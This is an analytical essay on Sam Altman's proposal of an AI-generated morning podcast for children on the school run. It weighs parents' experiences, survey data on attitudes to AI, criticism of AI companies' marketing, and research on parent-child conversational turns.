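A six-year-old may not care how much work went into a recording about sharks. In his conference talk *I let DaddyGPT parent my kids. Here's what I learned*, Stephen Remedios describes building a digital version of himself to help raise his children, who began to prefer it to him. One father's story is weak evidence, but it counts against the claim that children value a parent's effort above all, and it won't reassure many parents.

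### Who decides what to mention

QbitAI thought people were really bothered that the AI was starting to decide, in the parents' place, what a family talks about on the way to school and how. The agent would draw on a calendar, which contains what adults thought worth scheduling. Nora's father entered her game, but nobody entered the quarrel she had with her best friend on Monday or the rumour that the coach is about to replace her in goal. So on Tuesday the podcast opens brightly with the game, the one subject Nora would rather avoid. If her father had been doing the talking, he might have noticed her face in the mirror and asked about volcanoes instead.

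privacyux supports this with a 2009 study by Neustaedter, Brush and Greenberg, who interviewed 44 families about their calendars. They found that a calendar tells a family what is happening, and that the family members then work out between themselves what to do about it. Altman's podcast turns the entries straight into a story and skips the part that people used to do. The newsletter also describes an experiment from 2007 in which Davidoff, Lee, Dey and Zimmerman had working parents act out scenes with imaginary household technology. In one of them, a smart home negotiated with the other parent over who would collect their daughter. The families did find their children's activities a heavy burden to coordinate, but they felt that the work saved was not worth the risk of losing the tact with which they handled such things themselves.

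The parents in that experiment turned down software that negotiates, which is a bigger step than software that reads out the day's events. A defender of the podcast can also say that the father controls it. He chooses which calendars to connect and which interests to describe, and he can tell the agent never to mention the soccer team. A radio producer doesn't know Nora and gives her father no such control.

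This answer is good for general subjects but weaker for any particular morning, because the father wrote his instructions on Sunday and the quarrel happened on Monday. He can catch the problem by reading the script before they leave, but only if he already knows about the quarrel, which he might otherwise have learned about during the drive.

The defence also treats the father's choices as the family's. Nora and Ben have no say in a programme about them. privacyux cites a 2017 survey by Moser, Chen and Schoenebeck on parents who share information about their children. The children thought parents should ask permission more often than the parents thought necessary, and the parents thought they should ask more often than they did. But the children expected to be asked only sometimes. Nora's father could meet that standard by asking the children at dinner what they want in tomorrow's episode.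 They would then be talking about their day, which is what Hirsch wanted.

The newsletter suggests having the AI address the parent instead. In 2024, Dietz Smith and colleagues presented ContextQ, a system that generates questions for parents to ask their children, and the consultant imagines an app that sends three such questions to a parent's phone before the school pick-up. QbitAI would presumably approve, since it has said that AI may prepare a few topics. The software would still choose what to ask about, so this does not fully answer the objection that the family should choose. But the father would ask the questions himself, and he could drop the subject if Nora went quiet when he mentioned the game.

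## Why some parents welcome this kind of help

The best defence of the podcast begins with working parents' lack of time. In August 2024 the US Surgeon General issued an advisory on parents' well-being. According to Partnership on AI's *Can AI Apps Help Carry the Mental Load for Moms?*, the advisory describes how parents now work many more hours than in 1985 and also spend many more hours a week looking after their children. An agent that keeps track of games and birthdays could save them some time. Turning that information into a few minutes of audio should then take the parent little time, and it gives the family a programme of its own to listen to and talk about together.

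This version of the defence partly answers the Plugged In column's complaint that a parent must collect the details before the podcast can save any time. In a family that already lets an agent run its calendar, somebody has collected most of those details for other reasons. The podcast then takes little extra work, so it only has to be worth the three minutes spent listening to it.

A defender could add that the children can hear the podcast, whereas they don't see the calendar on a parent's phone. Ben, who is six, might stop asking whether today is a swimming day. But a reminder during the drive comes too late for Nora to pick up the shin guards she left at home, so the recording would be more useful at breakfast.

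Most parents who speak up for AI are defending the planning. Far fewer have defended the podcast.

### Parents who had already made one

Public defenders of Altman's suggestion are hard to find. Pudhari News' *ChatGPT Parenting* (2026), a Marathi-language report from the day after the post, calls his idea terrific in its headline. Its subheading says that some people praised the idea while others thought AI could not take a parent's place.

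Two parents who made podcasts for their own families before Altman's post provide more useful evidence. Both used NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns uploaded documents into a conversation between two AI hosts. Amanda Caswell, a mother of three who tests AI for a living, describes hers in Tom's Guide's *5 totally free and under-the-radar ways to use NotebookLM*. She uploaded family texts, schedules and funny remarks from her journal, and the hosts recapped the week as if it were breaking news. The family listened in the car on the way to soccer and couldn't stop laughing.

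This is very close to what Altman described, and it went well. But Caswell gave the tool much better material than a calendar. She had noticed and written down the funny remarks herself, and the programme looked back at a week the children had lived through, so they could enjoy hearing it exaggerated. A preview of a 4 pm game gives them less to laugh at. She was also writing about a single drive, and a joke that works once may not stay funny if it is repeated every weekday morning for a school year.

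The second parent wanted to replace a children's podcast that was a favourite of the son's but unbearable for adults. The family had listened to it on a drive from Florida to South Carolina, when audiobooks failed but children's podcasts worked. As Fortes explains in *Custom Kids' Podcasts With NotebookLM*, the parent began generating substitutes on subjects such as dinosaurs and the monsters in the *Zelda* video games. The parent includes the children's names, ages and interests in the instructions, and sometimes requests a quiz at the end, with a pause of a few seconds after each question for the children to answer.

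The family in that car would have been listening to a podcast anyway, so AI didn't replace a conversation. The quiz also gets the children talking, although only to a recording. But Fortes recommends making episodes in bulk and scheduling them, so they can't cover that day's soccer game, and admits to not always checking the sources closely. These podcasts are more like a cheap, personal version of children's radio than a briefing on the family's day.

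Shared listening is also more open than much of what children do with AI, because a parent and child hear the same recording and can talk about it. In Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026), the developmental psychologist Anne Maheux distinguishes an AI device used openly in the kitchen from a chatbot that a child uses alone in a bedroom. A recording on the car speakers is like the kitchen device, since the father hears every word his children hear. Maheux also thinks the stakes are different for an adult who hands over a skill he already has than for an adolescent still learning to deal with people. Nora's father is in the adult's position, since he already knows how to ask about a soccer game and won't forget how.

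### Parents who want help with planning

According to the Chinese-language Phoenix article of 2 August, Hally Peck, a mother of two, told Business Insider that she uses an AI assistant to manage her work schedule, school arrangements, after-school activities, birthday reminders and childcare. She and her husband both have very busy full-time jobs, so time is the most valuable thing they have. Like Altman's podcast, her assistant uses information about children's activities and birthdays, but she uses it to run the household and doesn't mention making recordings for her children.

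Other parents describe similar gains. In *I use AI to run my household* (2026), Cara Katz says she used to spend most Sundays planning the week for her family of three. Her daughter attends school for only two hours on two days a week, so Katz and her husband take turns looking after her and book a babysitter when both are working. Katz now plans the week with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and says scheduling saves her more time than anything else she does with AI at home. Kwait, another parent, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the family-planning app Ollie saves her up to five hours a week planning meals for picky eaters. In the same article, Courtney Johnson, a researcher with two children, says the app improved her relationship with her husband, which had involved daily texts about what to have for dinner.

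Some parents build their own tools. Whitney Stefko Dover, a Ford executive, made one called the Daily Dover to organise her family's activities, according to Business Insider's *Ford Exec Uses AI to Build Family ‘Chief of Staff’* (2026). She is one of a growing number of people who don't know how to program but build such tools by describing what they want in plain English.

The mothers in Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025) were divided. Sandy Shakoor, a public relations director with two young children, called ChatGPT an extended village for her parenting. Sarah Dooley, who has three children, said of her household, "Now there are three of us to do things." Dooley has a commercial interest, since she runs AI-Empowered Mom and, according to Axios' *5 questions with Austin's Sarah Dooley* (2026), is developing a family assistant called Em. But she also told Axios in July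 2026 that families give up their data, stories and privacy in exchange for cheap AI. Maayan Weiss, who has two toddlers, sometimes avoids AI outside work because she feels her thinking has become dull and wants to sharpen it.

Even enthusiasts tend to keep some distance from Altman. Tom's Guide's *I started using AI to manage parenting chaos* recommends AI for organising a household with three children. Its writer is probably Caswell, one of the few people known to have enjoyed a podcast about her own family. She adds that she does not mean robots raising her kids, or AI in the way Altman meant when he said he couldn't imagine raising children without ChatGPT.

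Companies already sell much of this help without the podcast. Van Leuven reported that Ollie, Cozi and Ava can read a family's emails and calendars, text the family about the day's important activities, remember birthdays, keep shared lists and flag deadlines for bills and registrations. Skylight and Cozyla make smart calendars that can show everyone the family's schedule, track children's rewards and display photographs. Ohai, from the founder of the childcare site Care.com, is another household assistant.

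A text from one of these apps would give Nora's father everything useful in Altman's example. He could read at breakfast that Nora plays at four and that Ben's birthday is on Saturday, then bring up both in the car himself. This would take him a few seconds and require no generated audio. Peck's and Katz's accounts are therefore good evidence for an agent that reads the calendar, but they give little support to the podcast, which has to be worth having as entertainment.

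Olivia French, a mother of three in Texas, asks AI for ways to start difficult conversations with her teenager and preteen, Braun-Silva reported in *From story time to stress relief* (2025). She doesn't always get good answers about failure or rejection, but they get her thinking, and she then has the conversation herself. QbitAI accepted that AI might suggest topics to a parent, so it would have little to object to here.

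### Brockman's post about OpenAI's staff

Greg Brockman's post of 1 August is relevant to both the planning and the podcast. In the text that Willison reproduces, Brockman describes employees who dislike getting requests from a colleague's ChatGPT over Slack, a workplace messaging service, though they would accept the same requests from the colleague. He took this as a sign of how much people care about relationships and helping each other. He wrote that they want AI to "give time back" or "enhance time together", not to become a layer that separates them.

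Planning software saves parents time. Nora probably won't mind that an agent found the deadline for soccer registration, because she never wanted to hear about it from her father. But she may well want to hear from him about the game. If an AI recording mentions the game and he doesn't, it has taken the place of a person she would rather have heard from, as the Slack messages do.

But some family podcasts are consistent with Brockman's post. Caswell's family laughing on the way to soccer is a fair example of AI enhancing time together. By Brockman's standard, the same three-minute recording could be welcome or a barrier, depending on whether anyone in the car talks during it or afterwards.

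Peck and Brockman don't really disagree, although the Phoenix article contrasts them on the grounds that parents like her want above all to save time. Brockman also named saving time as one of the things people want from AI. Both would presumably approve of an agent that sorts out the week's schedule, but Peck said nothing about letting one talk to her children.

An office is only loosely comparable to a car. A colleague who gets a Slack message has to do some work, and part of the irritation probably comes from getting a job from someone who didn't bother to ask in person. Nora and Ben only have to listen to the podcast. Brockman also gave only an impression of his colleagues' feelings, without numbers. Still, people who work at OpenAI ought to be more tolerant of ChatGPT than almost anyone, so it is significant that they dislike hearing from it in place of a colleague.

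### Mental load and who carries it

Much of what these parents want to hand over is mental load, the work of remembering, planning and coordinating what a household needs. For Nora's soccer, this includes noticing that registration closes on Friday, finding out that last year's boots no longer fit, arranging a lift home and remembering whose turn it is to bring the oranges. The game takes about an hour, but the parent does this work over weeks, often while doing something else, and the rest of the household may never notice it.

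The 2025 Axios article says that the mental load of coordinating childcare and family logistics still falls mostly on women, but gives no figures. WIRED's *Momfluencers Are Pitching AI as a Better ‘Coparent’ Than Men*, by Ej Dickson (June 2026), cites a 2022 Department of Labor survey in which employed American mothers spent 13.5 hours a week on chores and an average of 12.5 on childcare. Dickson also cites Pew Research Center data showing that fathers spend more than twice as much time on housework and childcare as they did fifty years ago, though women still do most of it.

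Hours of childcare are only a rough guide to mental load. A couple could split the hours evenly and still leave one parent to do nearly all the planning and remembering. For example, a mother might plan the whole week in the shower, while a father might spend an afternoon at the playground without planning anything.

An agent can remember the date of a game and send a reminder, but it won't notice that a child has been limping in old boots. Much of the work of raising children is also physical. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, wrote that the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands, but a chatbot can't do much of that work. Jane Alexander, who is building an AI product for parents, complained to Axios that AI can't do the dishes or vacuum, which is the help she wants.

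The evidence that AI lightens the load comes largely from people who like using it. Kwait's five hours is her own estimate, and it may be high because she likes the app. Hannah Ryu, a mother of two who works as an AI strategist, told Braun-Silva that AI takes some of the mental load off and leaves more time to be present with children. Parents who tried AI and gave up have less reason to talk to a reporter. When Scary Mommy's *Parenting Prompts* asked parents on social media, only a minority had used AI, mostly for routine jobs such as meal planning, and with mixed results. Tammy S., from Texas, had tried it for schedules and recipes and found it neither effective nor accurate.

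Errors matter because checking for them is mental load too. If the father no longer has to remember the schedule but has to compare the agent's version with the club's emails every evening, he may not have saved much effort. Researchers could test whether an app helps by giving it to randomly chosen families, making the others wait a few months, and asking both parents in each family to record how much planning they do. A drop in the mother's planning would show that the app helps. The records would also show whether the father was doing more than before.

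### Ej Dickson's question about fathers

Dickson's article, which has the subheading "Where are all the dads?", describes mothers who promote AI on social media as a kind of second parent. One of them is Lilian Schmidt, a brand consultant in Zurich, who had been spending two to three hours every night getting her daughter to sleep. ChatGPT suggested more stimulation before bed, such as chewing gum or jumping on a trampoline. The girl fell asleep within five minutes. Schmidt posted a video in June 2025 about turning ChatGPT into her "coparent", had 27,000 followers within three weeks and began selling a customised version of ChatGPT for $37.

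Dickson noticed that Schmidt's partner hardly appears in her videos, in which Schmidt does almost all the work, including the cooking, the shopping and the crafts with the children. Schmidt told her that he does help, but that mothers carry a great deal of invisible work, which takes time away from their children. The objection is that AI may help a woman get through an unfair share of the work faster without making the share any fairer. A couple who might have argued about who books the dentist can now leave it to an agent, which gives the father even less reason to get involved. Axios raised the same concern in 2025, writing that handing the planning to bots might ease stress or might "let male partners off the hook".

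Julia Freeland Fisher, who directs education research at the Clayton Christensen Institute, would extend the objection beyond fathers. She told Axios that AI, however useful, is another way of telling mothers that help "is not on the way" from other people or public support. The Partnership on AI essay similarly traces mothers' interest in AI to the lack of affordable childcare, paid leave and equal pay in the United States, though an AI agent that finds a babysitter does not lower the cost of hiring one.

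These concerns justify wanting more than an app, but they give an individual mother little reason to refuse one. Katz gets her Sundays back whether or not the household work is divided fairly, and turning off the agent wouldn't make anyone else plan the week. Peck's husband also has a demanding full-time job, so even an equal split might leave them both short of time. Dickson's objection is strongest when a father has time to help but uses the app as an excuse not to.

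AI could also shift some of the work to fathers. Dickson cites a 2025 study that found women were more than 20 per cent less likely than men to use generative AI in everyday life. A father who enjoys these tools might take over the family calendar because an AI agent makes it interesting, and so do planning he had always left to his wife. But the gap in use may be closing. By June 2025, 52.4 per cent of ChatGPT's active users had typically feminine first names, up from 17.6 per cent just after its release, according to Axios.

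The podcast could help Nora's parents share the family's planning, or it could leave that work to her mother. Suppose her mother keeps the calendar and her father does the school run. On Tuesday he learns about the game from the recording when the children do, so he can ask about it and perhaps offer to drive. But he may also decide that he never needs to look at the calendar because the podcast tells him what is in it every morning, and then her mother will go on filling it in alone.

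## The criticism of how AI companies sell to parents

Most of the tools that Katz, Peck and the other parents praised are sold by companies, and two articles about Altman's post criticised how AI companies sell their products. Dave Pell wrote in NextDraft that many AI executives are bad at marketing their own products and see the world very differently from "the rest of us". Kral, Freshour and Wei (2026) argued in *DaddyGPT*, a November opinion article for the American news site Truthout, that technology companies want to raise revenue by pushing AI on overworked and underpaid parents.

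These complaints are almost opposite. Pell thought the executives don't understand ordinary people, while Kral and colleagues thought the companies know very well which parents are tired enough to buy.

Both could be right, because the chief executive who posts on X and the staff who study what families will pay for are different people.

### What Altman has said about children and AI

Altman had been talking publicly about ChatGPT and his son for more than a year before the podcast post. In June 2025, when his son was four months old, Altman appeared on the first episode of OpenAI's podcast. Freedman (2025), in *OpenAI CEO says his kids will ‘never be smarter than AI’*, reported that he had used ChatGPT constantly for the first few weeks. By then he was asking it more about developmental stages, because he could "do the basics". He predicted that his children would never be smarter than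 AI and would not mind.

In the same episode, the host, Andrew Mayne, also described a parent who was bored of talking endlessly about Thomas the Tank Engine and had the child talk to ChatGPT's voice feature instead. Altman nodded and said, "Kids love Voice Mode in ChatGPT," according to TechRadar's *My kids will never be smarter than AI*. This parent used ChatGPT to replace a conversation with the child, which Altman's post about the school run never suggested. The article, written by a father, pointed out that OpenAI's guidelines said ChatGPT was not meant for children under 13, and that few older children want to discuss Thomas.

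Altman also warned in the episode that people would form "somewhat problematic or very problematic" parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments such as a fan's sense of being friends with an actor they have never met. Altman expected society to work out new guardrails. TechRadar's writer thought he sounded as if he was disclaiming responsibility for a problem that his own company was creating.

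In December 2025 Altman told Jimmy Fallon on *The Tonight Show* that he could not imagine working out how to raise a newborn without ChatGPT. The Express Tribune's *Sam Altman, OpenAI CEO and co-founder, says he can’t imagine parenting without ChatGPT* reports his example, in which another parent mentioned a six-month-old who was already crawling. His son wasn't crawling yet, and ChatGPT reassured Altman that this was normal. He also said he felt "kind of bad" about using it. The longer quotation in Kral and colleagues' article suggests that he was embarrassed about wasting a genius-level intelligence on why his son kept dropping pizza on the floor and laughing. The audience roared when he conceded that people had clearly managed without it for a long time.

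Altman was much more cautious in a 2026 interview with Laurie Segall, host of the podcast *Mostly Human*. Segall told him that in a sense he was raising her young son too, because his technology would reach every part of the boy's life. "I hope you don't let him use it yet," he replied, according to Fox News. He said his own son would not use it "for a while". His feelings about iPads and algorithmic feeds for small children had changed a lot, he said, and for now he wanted his son to play in the dirt.

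Much of Altman's position is consistent. He uses ChatGPT as an adult with questions about a child, and he expects AI to do some harm as well as a great deal of good. The podcast suggestion is nearly consistent with this, because the parent operates the software and the children never talk to it. The recording also ends after three minutes, unlike the feeds that worry him.

His cheerful remark about Voice Mode is hard to reconcile with what he told Segall. He may have changed his mind as his son grew from a baby into a toddler, as he says he did about iPads. It is also odd for him to recommend a daily AI podcast for someone else's children when he wants his own son to stay away from AI for now. He could answer that listening to a recording is different from using a chatbot, or that the children in the post are older, but he is not known to have said either.

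The interview gives some support to Pell's complaint about marketing. Altman said in it that he is strict about his own child, which could reassure parents, but the post did not mention this. Mullally (2026), in an October Irish Times column titled *No, you don’t need AI to read your child a bedtime story*, mocked Altman's self-satisfaction about raising a child with AI and joked that it would not even make the top 20 of his all-time nonsense.

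### Why likes on X are not a poll

Pell also claimed that executives like Altman see the world differently from everyone else, and his main evidence was that most of the responses resembled Hirsch's. By 8 August, Hirsch's reply had about 202,000 likes to the post's 11,000. If these were 213,000 votes in a poll, 95 per cent of people would have sided with Hirsch. The usual formula for a poll's margin of error is:

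margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people asked. With p at 0.95 and n at 213,000, the margin comes to about a tenth of a percentage point, far more precise than any ordinary opinion poll, but it would be meaningless because the formula assumes a random sample. The participants on X were people who happened to see the exchange. Anyone who saw both posts and didn't react wasn't counted, and anyone who liked both was counted twice. Many of the participants were probably not parents.

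Pollsters avoid this problem by choosing whom to ask. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) used a panel that Pew Research Center recruits by picking home addresses at random, which gives nearly every American adult a chance of selection. They then weighted the answers to match the population on gender, race, education, party and other traits. For the 5,023 adults surveyed, the formula gives a margin of error of 1.4 points on an evenly split question, and Pew reports 1.6. The people who like a post are not randomly selected, and more likes would not correct for that.

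Two other surveys are closer to the subject but have weaker samples. In spring 2026, YouGov asked Americans about AI and parenting. Its respondents had signed up to take surveys, and YouGov weighted the sample to resemble adult citizens. *AI and Parenting*, from the Chicago children's hospital Lurie Children's, describes an April 2026 survey of 1,004 parents, 65 per cent of them women, but does not explain how the hospital found them.

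No pollster is known to have asked about Altman's podcast suggestion, so the table gives the closest questions. Two of them are from later Pew surveys (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, in *Americans and AI 2026*; Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | How will the increased use of AI affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships? | Better 5%, worse 50%, neither 25%, not sure 20% |
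| Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | The same adults | How much would you let AI assist with your day-to-day tasks? | A lot 13%, a little 60%, not at all 27% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Does using chatbots help or hurt your own relationships? | Helps 6%, hurts 7%, neither 35%; most of the rest don't use chatbots |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | About 1,100 US adult citizens | Is it a good or bad idea for parents to ask AI for parenting advice? | Good 22%, bad 50%; among parents of under-18s, good 37%, bad 40% |
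| Lurie Children’s, April 2026 | 1,004 US parents | Have you used AI to help with parenting tasks? | Yes 81% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | Excited 9%, concerned 52%, equally both 37% |

### Do AI executives misjudge the public?

Polls support Pell on relationships. Ten times as many Americans expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships as expect it to make them better. Young adults use AI more and are more pessimistic about it, and 58 per cent of those under 30 expect it to make people worse at forming such relationships. The polling firm SSRS and the Project Liberty Institute got a similar result in October 2025, when 56 per cent of Americans in their survey expected AI to harm relationships, according to Edison Research's *Majority of 18-29-Year-Olds Believe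 AI Hurts Our Ability to Connect with Others* (2025).

This mood predated Altman's post. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent the following summer, according to Pew Research Center (2025), and has stayed within two points of that since. Soresi had complained that Altman was unaware of what the public cares about, and three years of nearly identical polls make that harder to excuse.

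But the public accepts AI for some tasks. In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 73 per cent were willing to let AI help with their daily tasks at least a little. About three-quarters thought AI should play some role in forecasting the weather, while two-thirds wanted it to play none in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73 per cent wanted none in advising people about their faith in God. People seem to mind AI more as the job gets more personal. Altman's podcast combines a chore, reading the calendar, with something more personal, chatting to a six-year-old about his birthday. He presented both as one "use case", and most of the critics responded to the chat.

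People also report milder effects than they predict. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about seven in ten chatbot users said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships, and the rest were split almost evenly between help and harm. The fear may be exaggerated, or people may be slow to notice a change in themselves. Most users also had little reason to expect a change, because they used chatbots mainly for work and for looking things up. Only 4 per cent of adults used them for companionship.

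Parents are more open to AI than other adults. In the YouGov survey, the public opposed asking AI for parenting advice by more than two to one, whereas parents were almost evenly divided, at 37 and 40 per cent. YouGov's percentages imply that parents of under-18s made up roughly a fifth of the sample, or about 200 people, so that difference is within the margin of error of around seven points. Fathers were keener than mothers, by 42 per cent to 32, but with perhaps a hundred of each, that gap could easily be chance.

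So Altman's most likely customers are less hostile than "the rest of us", but hardly enthusiastic. Only 17 per cent of parents in the YouGov surveys expected AI's effect on parenting to be mostly or entirely positive. When YouGov asked about letting children use AI tools, 30 per cent of parents called it a good idea and 42 per cent a bad one. Neither question exactly fits the podcast, because a parent uses the AI and the children hear the result.

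### What parents use AI for

A defender of Altman can reply that what people do is better evidence than what they tell pollsters, and that OpenAI would be unlikely to have so many customers if its executives didn't understand people. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34 per cent in 2025 to 44 per cent in 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly between the two surveys.

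The Lurie Children's survey is the best evidence for this reply. Besides the 81 per cent who had used AI for parenting, two-thirds of parents said it had reduced their mental load, and nine in ten believed it made parenting easier. The sample is not described and could easily contain too many enthusiasts, but one result can be checked against a YouGov survey that used a different panel. Lurie puts the use of AI for health or medical information at 53 per cent, and YouGov found that 50 per cent of parents had used it for health advice.

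Regular use is much lower than 81 per cent. Only 15 per cent of the parents who had used AI for parenting did so every day, or about 12 per cent of all the parents surveyed. The market analysis firm Sensor Tower estimates that almost one in four American parents with a smartphone used ChatGPT between April and June 2026, up from 16 per cent a year earlier, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. This estimate is compatible with the Lurie survey's figures because it covers one product over three months, while the survey covers any AI at any time.

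After health, the most common uses in the Lurie survey were meal planning (49 per cent), advice on behaviour (43), homework (42) and planning activities or crafts (37). In nearly all of these, the parent asks AI a question and then deals with the child in person, as Altman did when he asked about crawling. The survey shows that parents want AI's help, mostly in this form, but it is weak evidence that they want a recording that talks to their children.

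A third of the parents also believed other parents would judge them for using AI, and 16 per cent felt guilty about using it.

### The products for families

Kral and colleagues argue that companies are creating a market out of parents' difficulties, so wide use would not reassure them. Investors noticed this market well before Altman's post. In November 2024 Justine Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked on X what would happen if parents could get much more personal support around the clock, according to *Forget the Nanny, Check the Chatbot. AI May Soon Help With Parenting* (2024). Her firm invests in AI companies, so she could gain if this forecast came true.

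In July 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was hiring a product manager for families. OpenAI's advertisement, *Product Manager, Families* (2026), is dated 5 May. The job offered $293,000 to $325,000 a year plus equity and involved setting the strategy for families, caregivers and older adults across all of OpenAI's products. Applicants needed at least seven years' experience, and the position has since closed.

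The hiring makes commercial sense if Sensor Tower's estimates are right. In those estimates, people aged 35 and over made up 31 per cent of ChatGPT's users worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, up from 26 per cent a year earlier, while the share aged 18 to 24 fell from 34 to 29 per cent. Ben Bajarin, who runs the consultancy Creative Strategies, compared the move to the path that Google, Apple and Meta took as their products became part of daily life. eWeek's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to Become Your Family's AI Assistant* reports TechCrunch's view that OpenAI is building on things families already do with AI, such as tax preparation and household planning. This counts somewhat against the idea that the company is inventing the need.

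OpenAI may also want to put a device in people's homes. A week before Altman's post, Axios relayed a Bloomberg report that the company's first device would be a portable smart speaker without a screen, meant as a "humanlike AI companion that lives in the home". A speaker in the kitchen could play a morning programme at breakfast.

For teenagers, OpenAI has concentrated on safety. It first added parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, restrict features and be notified of concerns about the teenager's well-being, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*. On 18 August 2026, less than three weeks after the podcast post, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, for ages 13 to 17. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* that this version blocks romantic and sexual chats, restricts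 content about suicide and self-harm, and isn't allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. OpenAI estimates users' ages instead of verifying them, using signs such as the kinds of questions a person asks, and moves anyone who seems to be under 18 to the teen version.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens while facing a string of lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths, ABC13 Houston reported in *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). Parents who have read about those cases have reason to hesitate before giving OpenAI any part in a child's morning, even through a non-interactive recording.

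None of these protections is designed for Nora and Ben, who are nine and six. Altman's podcast would reach them through their father's account, leaving him to do all the checking. Stephen Balkam, who heads the Family Online Safety Institute, told TechCrunch that OpenAI was practising safety by redesign, which means adapting a product not built with children in mind, and that he considered this very necessary. His institute had just surveyed more than 4,000 families in the United States and Australia. In the survey, 27 per cent of American parents thought their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38 per cent of the children said they had.

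Meta's StoryKit is the product most like the podcast Altman suggested. The user creates or photographs a character, then picks a setting, such as an enchanted forest, and a lesson, such as kindness or courage. The app then produces an illustrated story with narration and original music, according to 9to5Mac's *Meta testing StoryKit, an AI iPhone app that creates ‘personalized children’s stories’*. 9to5Mac found the app in Apple's App Store in Mexico but not in the United States. Jha (2026), in *Meta tests StoryKit AI App for personalised children’s bedtime stories*, described a limited pilot in a few countries and said Meta was waiting for feedback before deciding whether to expand it.

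Kral and colleagues single out StoryKit's promise that users "don't need to write a single word". A parent who reads a picture book aloud doesn't write a word either, but is still telling the story. StoryKit can make the child the hero, which a picture book from the library can't, but its narration also lets the parent leave the room. It therefore threatens time together more than a podcast in a car does, since the parent in the car has to stay and listen.

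### Do the companies exploit tired parents?

The companies do aim at the parents Kral and colleagues describe. Axios reported in 2025 that AI makers were targeting overwhelmed mothers with the promise of a personal assistant that was free or much cheaper than hiring a person. OpenAI Academy, the company's training site, offers a course called *AI @ Home* (2025) for people juggling work, caregiving and housework with "very little time or support". It runs the course with Goodwill Keystone, which has long worked with job seekers and families on tight budgets.

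The course probably comes from both a wish to help and a wish to find customers. Selling to tired people is not exploitation in itself. Companies have sold dishwashers and washing machines to overworked parents for generations, and few people object, because the machines do the work. AI deserves the same treatment if it also does the work, so whether the charge of exploitation is fair depends on how much help parents get for their money and data.

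Parents in the Lurie Children's survey estimated that AI saved them an average of 58 minutes a week, or about 50 hours a year. That is useful, but it is only about 5 per cent of the nearly 20 hours a week that Simo says an average household spends on domestic work, logistics and errands. A company that sells AI as the answer to overwork is therefore overselling it. The parents may also not have subtracted the time they spend checking the answers, and half of them say they always check parenting advice from AI.

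Kral and colleagues' charge would be more serious if the companies needed parents to stay overworked. Partnership on AI argues that mothers turn to AI partly because they lack affordable childcare. If so, a company that profits from the shortage has little reason to want it to end. But parents with good, affordable childcare would still have to plan meals and remember birthdays, and they would have more money to spend on an assistant. There is no sign that OpenAI or Meta has opposed public help for parents.

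The podcast is a poor example of AI companies selling relief to overworked parents, because the parents most likely to make one have free time on a Sunday evening and some interest in the technology.

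## Whether a daily recording would reduce talk between parents and children

Hirsch's question implies that a podcast in the car replaces a conversation, while defenders say that a recording can start one. Of the critics' three arguments, the one about lost talk is easiest to test, because anyone with a microphone and the family's permission could count what people say on the drive. Psychologists have counted talk at home for years, mostly between parents and very young children, and often with a television on. Their results give some idea of what the podcast might do, but they apply only loosely to a six-year-old and a nine-year-old in a car.

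### Why researchers count turns

Many of these researchers count conversational turns, in which a child or an adult speaks and the other answers within five seconds. If Nora's father says "Big game today" and she tells him it's off, that is one turn. However much he says, there is no turn unless she answers. A 450-word episode adds no turns unless it gets the father and children talking to each other.

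Romeo, Leonard and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the 30-Million-Word Gap*, had 36 children aged four to six wear a small audio recorder for a weekend. Software called LENA counted the adults' words, the child's utterances and the conversational turns between them, and the researchers used each child's busiest hour. The children averaged 181 turns in that hour, with a range of 86 to 330.

Children who had more conversational turns scored higher on tests of vocabulary and grammar, and this link remained after the researchers adjusted for the parents' education and income. Children who heard more adult words also scored higher, but that link weakened after the adjustment. Every 11 extra turns an hour was associated with about one more point on the tests. The average score is 100, and roughly two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115.

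The children also listened to short stories in a brain scanner, with some stories played backwards. When the stories played forwards, children who had more conversational turns at home showed more activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference in brain activity explained about half of the link between turns and test scores.

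None of this proves that conversational turns improve a child's language. A child who speaks well is easier to talk to, so good language could produce the turns. Romeo and colleagues gave a partial answer. If good language produced the turns, they argued, talkative children should have scored best, but the child's own utterances were the weakest of the three predictors. They still wrote that "causation cannot be implied".

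Romeo et al. (2021) came closer to testing whether more conversation improves children's language. They randomly assigned 52 children, mostly from poorer families, to a family programme or a group that carried on as usual. Parents in the programme met in small groups for about nine weeks and learned, among other things, to let the child speak first and to ask open-ended questions. Afterwards, conversational turns had risen by about four an hour in these families and fallen by about seven in the others. But the children's language scores rose almost equally, by 3.7 points with the programme and 3.5 without it. Within the programme, children whose turns rose most also improved most, which is encouraging but is still a correlation. Ten weeks may also be too short for a small change in conversation to affect a test score.

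A trial with babies had a clearer result. LENA's *Not just ‘baby talk’* describes how Naja Ferjan Ramírez and colleagues coached parents to use parentese, the slow, high-pitched, exaggerated speech that many adults use with babies. Conversational turns in the coached families rose sharply between 14 and 18 months, and their children said real words such as "banana" almost twice as often as other children. The coaching changed how the parents spoke as well as how often they took turns, so the children's gains can't all be attributed to the extra turns.

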